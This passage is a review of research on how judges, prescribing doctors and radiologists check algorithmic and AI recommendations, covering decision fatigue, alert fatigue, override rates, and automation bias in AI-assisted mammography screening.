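If judges tire over a long run of decisions, they might increasingly accept what others propose. The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel, where Danziger and colleagues reported that judges were 60 percentage points more likely to grant parole at the start of a session or just after a break than at the end. They argued that refusing parole was the easier choice for a tired judge. Other researchers have challenged this interpretation with explanations that don't involve fatigue.

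Shroff and Vamvourellis (2023), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, looked for the same effect in 96,318 bail decisions that 41 judges in a large US city made without an algorithm. Each judge typically worked an eight-hour shift with one meal break and generally heard cases in the order of arrest.

The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, mostly because the mix of cases and defendants changed. After adjusting for such differences, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated that the release rate was about six points lower at 1 p.m. than at 10 a.m., and about six points lower at 9.15 p.m. than at 6 p.m. It did not decline in the sessions after lunch or dinner.

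Meals did not restore the release rate either. It was only 0.5 points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before, with a plausible range from a two-point fall to a three-point rise. If tiredness had caused the morning decline, a break of more than an hour should have reversed at least some of it.

A second test measures deference more directly. In 39,157 of the cases, Shroff and Vamvourellis compared the judge's decision with the prosecutor's request, which serves as a human recommendation. Judges agreed with 99% of requests for release but set money bail in only 57% of the cases where prosecutors asked for it. Agreement did not rise as a session went on, and it did not change significantly after lunch. Torres and Williams, in a much smaller study of 284 New Jersey cases, also found no sign that fatigue affected whether judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations,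 though they found some evidence that tired judges engaged less with defendants.

These results count against a strong version of the claim that tired judges simply accept what they are given. They are weaker evidence about how judges treat algorithmic recommendations. Judges know to discount a prosecutor's request because it comes from one side of the case, whereas a risk score looks neutral. Prosecutors may also get tired and change their requests. And judges refused to set bail so often that agreeing with prosecutors may not have been the easier option.

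The time of day is also a poor measure of caseload. Arraignments were fairly steady through most of the day, so Shroff and Vamvourellis compared fresher judges with more tired ones, not busy days with quiet ones. A judge with 20 cases and a judge with 80 could be equally fresh at 10 a.m., but the second would have much less time for each case.

### Sentencing and parole

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on both pretrial and sentencing decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite sentencing research by Stevenson and Doleac as one of several studies in which judges often overrode an algorithm. Albright cites the same researchers for evidence that decision-makers can respond differently to a score depending on the defendant's age or social background.

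Albright describes an older study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which, unlike in most bail research, some recommendations were known to be wrong. The study examined sentencing guidelines, which are used to calculate a recommended sentence from the facts of a case. People sometimes made mistakes in the calculation, making the recommendation too high or too low. Sentences moved in the direction of the mistake, even after the researchers accounted for other features of the case. Judges evidently failed to catch or fully correct some of the errors, although checking would have required only redoing the calculation. The guidelines were not AI, but the study comes close to measuring error detection in real cases.

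Without a mistake of that kind, it is difficult to tell whether a judge was right to override a risk score at sentencing. Angelova and colleagues could evaluate bail decisions because the law gave judges one measurable aim, preventing misconduct before trial. At sentencing, judges may also consider how serious the crime was, what punishment it deserves and whether a sentence will deter others. A risk tool usually covers only some of these aims.

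Suppose a tool rates a burglar as low-risk and recommends probation, but the judge orders a year in prison because the burglar terrorised an elderly victim. If the burglar never offends again, the prediction was right, but the judge wasn't necessarily wrong. Comparing overrides at equal release rates would count this override as a mistake because the method measures only reoffending. The record would look the same if the judge had ordered prison because they hadn't read the file.

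Parole is in principle easier to score because the risk of a new crime carries more weight, but boards may have other aims too. Pennsylvania's parole board has a tool based on a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find no other use of advanced machine learning in criminal risk assessment, so nearly everything known about judges and algorithms comes from short checklists. A judge can verify nine facts about a defendant's age and record in a few minutes, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had training in the scoring system. They could not check a large AI model's recommendation in the same way.

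### What court evidence can show about caseload

None of these court studies varied judges' caseloads to measure the effect on how often they overrode an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point to large gaps in research on how judges' responses to AI advice vary with the decision-making environment, and caseload is part of that environment.

The studies show that judges can decide very quickly and still override recommendations often. Kentucky judges had a few minutes on the phone. Utah judges had a thin file and no hearing, yet they rejected about half of the recommendations they saw. A court therefore can't infer from speed alone that judges are approving a machine's advice automatically. Frequent overrides aren't reassuring on their own either, because most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode no better than chance.

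The evidence lacks a comparison with the same judges when they have more time. They might search more criminal records, follow good recommendations more often and choose their overrides better. Or they might spend the extra minutes on details that mislead them, as the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done.

Existing trials could partly answer the question if researchers matched them to records of how many cases each judge had that day. In Utah, for example, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six points overall. If judges rely more on recommendations when they are rushed, that effect should be larger on busy days. Random assignment would make cases with and without a visible score comparable on any given day, but busy days might bring different kinds of arrests, for which judges find a score more or less persuasive. A larger effect also would not show whether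 rushed judges were accepting more of the algorithm's mistakes or more of its good advice.

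## Medication alerts and clinical reminders

Doctors override medication alerts more often than judges reject risk scores, and in some hospitals they override nearly all alerts. The higher rate doesn't mean doctors check more carefully, because a judge usually sees the score before ruling, while an alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, and the doctor can often dismiss it with one click.

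### How an alert interrupts a prescriber

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) describes the alert system at a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. When a doctor tried to sign a set of orders, the software compared them with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If it found a possible problem, a window popped up and the doctor had to respond before continuing. Clicking "Override" closed the window and placed the order. Clicking "Erase Order" accepted the alert and cancelled the order, so a doctor who still wanted to treat the patient's condition had to find another way. For a drug interaction, the window named only the categories of drug involved, and the doctor had to click again to see which drugs they were and how serious the danger was. A single order could trigger 18 or more alerts, all in the same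 font and colour.

Doctors dismiss these alerts by default, so if a heavy caseload pushed them towards the default, they would override more. Making an alert harder to dismiss seems to change what doctors do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so how hard each alert was to dismiss can't explain the whole gap.

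### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

The best-known estimate, that doctors override 49% to 96% of alerts, comes from a 2006 review reprinted in van der Sijs's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The range covers alerts about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions, among others, but excludes serious overdose alerts, of which doctors overrode about a quarter. For interactions alone, the rates in the review run from 35% to 96%, though the 35% may reflect how one study sorted its alerts. Poly and colleagues' newer review of 23 studies found overall override rates from 46% to 96%.

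Researchers usually judge whether overrides were appropriate by having pharmacists or doctors compare the patient's chart with clinical guidelines. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate in primary care practices near Boston. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors there accepted 40% of the rest. But the sample came from the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so it may not represent their colleagues. In the studies that Poly and colleagues tabulate, reviewers considered between 0% and 84% of interaction overrides appropriate.

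Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, definite or potential drug harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) cites an estimate that US clinicians wrongly overrode 5.5 million drug alerts in 2014, leading to about 196,600 cases of harm.

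Even when most overrides are appropriate, doctors may be doing very little checking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts should change the prescription and the other 900 are irrelevant. A doctor who dismisses 95% of them at random, without reading them, makes 950 overrides. Chart reviewers would judge 90% of those appropriate, because 90% of the alerts were irrelevant. A second doctor considers each patient and overrides 880 irrelevant alerts and 20 important ones, for an override rate of 90%, with 98% of the overrides appropriate. The two doctors look similar on both measures, but the first acts on five of the 100 important alerts and the second acts on 80.

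Van der Sijs distinguishes several events that look the same in the record. A doctor may ignore an alert, misunderstand it, click the wrong button, or decide that the benefit outweighs the risk. Only the last is a judgement about the patient. A doctor who dismisses a drug interaction alert without reading it may still be right, for instance if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, but would have dismissed a serious warning in the same way.

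Asking doctors for a reason doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert at a large Alabama hospital was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often picked a meaningless reason, such as the preselected one. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), a survey at a Japanese university hospital, 55% of prescribers agreed that they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. Only a quarter of the hospital's doctors and dentists responded, so the true share could be quite different.

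### Overload and desensitisation

The usual explanation for unread alerts is *alert fatigue*, a mental state in which alerts take up so much of a doctor's time and energy that the doctor ignores even important ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible causes. One is *cognitive overload*, in which clinicians get more information than they can sort through. If so, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated work or more useless alerts. The other is *desensitisation*, in which people stop responding to an alert as they get used to it. In that case, acceptance should be highest when an alert is new and then decline.

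Ancker and colleagues analysed records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners who provided primary care at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

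The table compares how often clinicians accepted reminders. A ratio below 1 means lower acceptance. Every ratio except the one for patients is adjusted for other differences between clinicians.

| Difference between clinicians | Ratio of acceptance rates | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more patients a year | 1.00 | 0.98–1.02 |
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 | 1.00–1.02 |
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 | 0.60–0.82 |
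| 5 percentage points more repeated reminders | 0.90 | 0.86–0.95 |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 | 1.39–2.64 |

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a much smaller share of them, while the number of patients or visits made no difference. If each additional reminder multiplies the acceptance rate by 0.70, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% when there are four and about 10% when there are five. Adding reminders would then reduce the average number accepted per visit from 0.60 to 0.56 to 0.49. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop. The study compared different clinicians and did not add reminders to anyone's screen, so the clinicians who saw more of them may also have had less useful ones.

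Repeated reminders, meaning those that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, were also associated with lower acceptance. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88% of its repeats, and the figure for drug alerts was 99.9%. Some of that may be habit, but a clinician who had a good reason to override an alert the first time may still have that reason when it appears again.

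These results support part of the overload explanation. Clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders, though, as the last row of the table shows, and this doesn't fit. Ancker and colleagues suspect that something they did not measure, such as patients taking many drugs, explains it. Clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that acceptance could hardly fall further, so those alerts were little help in testing either explanation.

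Ancker and colleagues measured workload by counting patients and visits over a whole year, so a clinician who worked five days a week would seem to have a heavier workload than one who worked two, even if both had the same time for each patient. They had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Their results are therefore evidence about annual caseload and prompts per case. The results don't establish that being busy has no effect, since a doctor who is running an hour late might still dismiss more alerts.

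The evidence against desensitisation is also limited. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But clinicians who already receive thousands of reminders a year may treat a new one like the others from the first day. In an earlier experiment that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

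### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ancker and colleagues' records are now more than 13 years old, but the number of alerts remains a problem. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports 850,672 medication alerts in one set of hospital records for 2023, with an override rate of 98%. Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts at the Alabama hospital in the same year, or about 11 for each patient who triggered any. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. The severity of the recorded reaction had very little influence on the override rate, which was 98.5% for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for milder ones.

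Many of these overrides were probably reasonable. Only about 10% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before.

Doctors describe both overload and desensitisation from alerts. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some found it tiring to work out what alerts meant, while others clicked through them automatically. They cited time pressure among other influences. One doctor said the habit of clicking through alerts returned after a long spell without a mistake. But some said that an alert they quickly overrode had still made them think, so a fast response doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the alert.

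Doctors respond much more often to some specific alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about painkillers that a patient's genes may make riskier. Doctors accepted 63% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, showing no sign that they had become desensitised. They accepted 40% when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers and 96% when the patient had none. Emergency doctors accepted 72 of 75 alerts, which suggests that doctors in a hurried setting do not necessarily dismiss alerts, although their patients may more often have been new to the drugs.

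In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), the share of sinus infection patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after an alert was switched on. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to respond to it. They may be able to follow simple advice in that time, but they would rarely be able to investigate whether it was wrong.

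### Removing low-value alerts

If irrelevant alerts cause fatigue, removing them should make doctors pay more attention to the rest. Knight and colleagues tested this when the Baltimore hospital stopped showing intermediate-severity interaction alerts in January 2014. They compared the five months before and after the change, focusing on orders that triggered only one alert because it was clear which alert the doctor was responding to.

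The acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose only 1.8 percentage points, from 2.1% to 3.9%, though this was a relative increase of 85.7%. The number of accepted alerts fell from 398 to 175 because there were far fewer alerts.

The increase may not reflect any change in doctors' behaviour. The hospital could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, so Knight and colleagues compared both types together in that period with severe alerts alone in the later one. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts (175 of about 4,461) and 1.5% of intermediate alerts (223 of the other 14,756), excluding the intermediate alerts would raise the acceptance rate from 2.1% to 3.9%.

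Acceptance of other alerts is a better test, and it did not improve. It stayed at 7.7% for duplicate prescriptions and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergies. The reduction in alerts may have been too small to relieve fatigue, since 16% of medication orders still triggered at least one, down from 26%. Other studies have had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts, down from 93%, after a hospital retired irrelevant ones. Knight and colleagues cite two that found no change in acceptance.

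Alerts that doctors dislike can still influence them. The Japanese hospital removed two kinds of alert, which together appeared about 13,000 times a month. One warned that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions of seven or more drugs. After it was removed, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a small but statistically significant increase, although Takizawa and colleagues conclude that prescribing did not change significantly. They observed no harm to patients and did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

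Hospitals may also have little routine pressure to remove alerts. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), staff said that their hospital's information systems administration considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, regardless of acceptance rates or patient outcomes. The hospital changed or retired few old alerts.

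### Filtering alerts by patient history and machine learning

Software can use the patient's record to decide which alerts to show, instead of removing a whole class of them. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts because the patient has already received the drug. The lower figure is safer because it counts only alerts for patients who received the drug after the hospital recorded the allergy. The higher figure includes patients who received it only beforehand, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Suppressing even the smaller group of alerts is safe only if those patients tolerated the drug. If doctors override alerts out of habit, a later dose shows only that someone dismissed the warning.

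Machine learning can base alerts on more of the patient's record. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a commercial system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rule-based software, it produced close to 100 times fewer alerts, but they were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If it were the total number of changes, each new alert would have to be about 800 times as effective as an old one, which is impossible if even 1% of the old alerts led to a change. As a rate, it implies that the total number of changes fell by about 92%. That could be worthwhile if most of the lost changes were unnecessary, but some might have prevented harm.

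In a separate study at two Boston medical centres, reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid, and the existing software would have missed 68% of all MedAware's alerts. This is good evidence that machine learning can find relevant problems that fixed rules miss. The study doesn't show how many dangerous prescriptions MedAware missed, because the reviewers sampled only prescriptions it had flagged. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes HELIOT, a prototype filter that combines written allergy histories with drug data. It outperformed conventional rules, but on synthetic patients.

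## Reading medical images with AI

Radiologists who read screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) can give the images their full attention, whereas doctors who dismiss medication alerts are usually in the middle of another task. The work is repetitive, and cancers are rare, at about six per 1,000 women in Germany's screening programme. Screening also provides better evidence than bail decisions or prescribing about whether reviewers check recommendations, because many missed cancers are diagnosed within a few years.

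In most European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the case and decide whether to *recall* her (invite her back for more tests).

### Three ways to use AI in breast screening

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes three ways to use AI in screening. AI can mark suspicious areas on the image while the radiologist makes the decision. It can replace one of the two human readers, with radiologists settling any disagreement between the AI and the remaining reader. Or it can sort scans by risk, so that the riskiest get two readers and the rest get one or none.

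How humans check the AI depends on how it is used. A radiologist who works beside the AI sees its marks while forming a view. When AI replaces one of two readers, the remaining reader works independently, and only the people who settle disagreements review the AI's recommendation. When AI sorts scans by risk, its score determines how much human attention each scan gets, so a cancer rated as low-risk may get very little.

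Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Using AI to sort examinations and using it to replace a reader both found about as many cancers as conventional reading. Sorting also reduced recalls by 11% and first readings by 44% to 70%, while replacement had no clear effect on recalls. Only two studies tested AI as an aid to the reader, too few for a precise estimate. Most of the 13 studies simulated the AI's use on past scans, so they can't show how radiologists change their checking when they know the AI's assessment.

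### How German radiologists divided their time

The best source on this is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which covers real screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

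The AI tagged the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, so radiologists could see the tag before they read the scan. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans to be normal, an alert then marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the AI's suggestion.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for scans with no tag and 99 seconds for safety-net scans. The 99 seconds probably includes both the first reading and the second look. Mean times were longer, at 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others. Radiologists therefore spent much more than 16 seconds on some of the scans tagged normal, unless interruptions inflated the means.

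Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and many used it to read the scans the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it normal. After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

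The adjustment makes a big difference. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results when they tested their method in several ways, but a randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment.

Much of the gain may have come from the safety net. Its alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted 1,077, or 48%, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated overall gain of 1.0. Hospital doctors accept only a few per cent of drug alerts, but those alerts appear constantly and most are irrelevant. The safety net's alert appeared on fewer than one scan in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also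 right, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

### Is 16 seconds a poor check?

Sixteen seconds is closer to normal practice than it sounds. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report a median of 25 seconds for ordinary readings in Norway, where two radiologists read every scan, in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Scans tagged as normal are also the easiest, and radiologists might have read them quickly without a tag. The German study could not measure reading times without AI, so it can't show how much time the tag saved.

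The case for reading these scans quickly is that they contain very few cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the number of readings would have fallen by 57%.

Overriding the "normal" tag rarely helped. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose scans had the tag, and 20 of them had cancer. That is 94 needless recalls for every cancer found, compared with about five among the other scans. The time spent per cancer differed even more. At the mean reading times, reading every tagged-normal scan once takes about 84 hours for each cancer found, compared with about 1.2 hours for all the other scans.

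But these averages don't show what an extra minute on a tagged-normal scan would find. A comparison with tagged-normal scans in the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer for the final report, gives a rough idea. The percentages and rates below come from Eisemann and colleagues' raw counts.

| Scans the AI tagged normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
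|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists questioned the AI's verdict equally often in both groups but found just over half as many cancers per scan when they used the AI's viewer. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. This is the pattern to expect if quick reading lowers a reviewer's sensitivity.

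The evidence is weak because it rests on 45 cancers, and a gap this size could just about be due to chance. The groups were also not randomly assigned. Some control-group radiologists had seen the tag in their worklist, and some may have switched to their usual software because a scan looked odd and that software had better tools for examining it. Even if the whole gap is real, the 16 cancers missed are far fewer than the 204 that followed safety-net alerts.

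Quick reading therefore looks like a sensible way to divide time between scans, but it may do little to catch what the AI misses. Catching those misses would matter more if the AI got worse, for example after a change to the X-ray machines. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, the company monitored the AI's output, which would probably reveal a sudden fault sooner than individual radiologists could.

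The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they do now. Removing the scans tagged as normal would make cancers about two and a half times as common among the rest, and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), made this point about sorting in general, but noted that removing half the scans in a North American programme would raise the cancer rate only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

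### A randomised trial of sorting in Sweden

The strongest evidence for risk-based sorting comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the intervention group, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

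*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. The remaining cancers were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. There were 82 of these with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is 12% fewer, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. In the trial's interim results, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

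The share of cancers caught rose mainly because screening found more of them, and much less because there were fewer interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening round. Finding them early may still help, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

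MASAI compared two complete screening procedures, so it can't show how often a radiologist working alone caught a mistake by the AI. It does show that a programme can remove nearly half its readings without finding fewer cancers. If radiologists kept the same hours and read scans from the same number of women, each remaining reading could take almost 80% longer. A programme could instead use the saved time to screen more women or employ fewer radiologists, in which case radiologists would not have more time per scan.

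### When radiologists overrule the AI

Replacing one reader with AI reduces the number of human readings but creates more disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past scans from about 45,600 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google, and had pairs of radiologists or other trained readers settle the cases that needed arbitration.

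The final results were about as good as with two human readers. The number of first-stage readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading and estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40%. The counts they report imply a fall closer to a third.

The pairs often overruled the AI and were usually right. By a rough calculation, arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms raised by the AI or the first reader. However, the pairs also rejected 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. The original screening had missed 80 of these, which doctors found between screening rounds or at the next one, so agreeing with the AI could have meant earlier treatment.

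Not all 93 decisions were careless. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked only the wrong place. It was right to recommend recalling these women, but anyone who checked the mark would have found nothing there. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the pair still rejected its advice.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, timed similar decisions during live screening in north-east Scotland. After the usual two readings, the AI flagged 1,345 scans that radiologists had not recalled, and radiologists looked at them again.

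| Length of second look | Scans | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 5.3% | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 16.7% | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 31.3% | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 50.0% | 0 |

Radiologists recalled patients more often after longer looks, probably because they spent longer on scans that worried them. A quick dismissal could also be well founded. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, radiologists cited the lack of noticeable change since an earlier mammogram, which can be quick to check and informative. The three cancers found within 30 seconds show that some quick looks were effective. It will take three years of follow-up to learn how many cancers the quick looks missed.

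Replacing a reader with AI may do little to reduce radiologists' workload. Hovda and colleagues estimate that it would halve screen-reading time in Norway but free only 4.5% of radiologists' total working time at breast centres. If the change also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra follow-up tests would take more time than the AI saved.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Live screening contains too few known AI errors to study in detail how radiologists respond to them, so researchers have deliberately shown radiologists wrong results. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in the experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Radiologists placed each mammogram in a standard category of suspicion, with the help of suggestions that were presented as an AI's but did not come from one. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of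 the next 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine radiologists on brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. The table shows both sets of results by the radiologists' level of experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Same brain scans rated clear, false AI mark |
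|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced readers ignored the false aneurysm marks, but that result comes from only 30 readings. In the mammogram study, even the most experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

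Dratsch and colleagues' figures probably exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. The researchers did not measure the radiologists' accuracy without AI, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones. An answer also counted as incorrect if the radiologist rejected the AI's wrong category but chose another wrong one, so radiologists may have overridden more of the AI's errors than the table suggests.

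An AI can also mislead readers by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers caught a median of 71% of these without the AI and 39% with it. The relative drop is similar to the one in the German raw counts, although the German evidence is much less certain.

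False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. On 14 scans where the AI wrongly marked something, readers correctly called a median of 21% normal on their own and 39% with the AI. The AI attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an example in which the AI's false marks had scores of 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. But everyone had the AI in the second round, so some of the change may have come from reading the same scans twice.

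Taib and colleagues used far more AI errors than readers would meet at work, and their readers' decisions affected no patients. Their result still fits with eye-tracking evidence. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that in a separate 2025 experiment, radiologists with AI looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. They were also more accurate overall, according to *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Looking less at unmarked tissue saves effort when the AI is right, but makes it easier to miss a cancer that the AI has missed too.

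### Reading speed, busy shifts and missed findings

Radiologists also miss things without AI, and they seem to miss more when they are busy. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study that linked errors in reading brain and spine scans to higher-volume shifts. The researchers matched each scan that had a reading error with up to two error-free scans of the same type, read by the same radiologist. Differences in skill between radiologists therefore can't explain the link, though harder cases on busy shifts might.

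The effect of speed may be fairly small for each scan. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (2024) cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. A radiologist who normally misses 10% of findings would then miss 12.5%. On Lijo's search curve, by contrast, cutting a check from six minutes to three raises the share of missed errors from 30% to 55%. Speed may affect experienced radiologists less than the curve implies because they recognise many abnormalities quickly. But a radiologist who reads twice as many scans at the higher miss rate would still miss two and a half times as many findings in a day.

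The effect of volume is hard to separate from that of tiredness. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, found significantly more major discrepancies in scans read overnight. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) reports slightly fewer corrections at night than during the day, though the difference was not significant. Radiologists in that study wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The lighter workload, along with compulsory rest before night shifts, may have offset the late hours.

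None of these imaging studies varied both the caseload and the AI's help. The pathology experiment with a ten-second countdown comes closest, but it limited the time for each image and did not change the number of images waiting. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations of different AI arrangements assume workload has no effect on how well people read images.

Some evidence covers workload and AI together, but it concerns burnout rather than missed findings. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a survey of 6,726 radiologists in China in which burnout was slightly more common among AI users (40.9%) than among other radiologists (38.6%). Using AI under a high workload was associated with additional risk of burnout. A second Chinese survey found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Neither survey can show that AI caused the difference.

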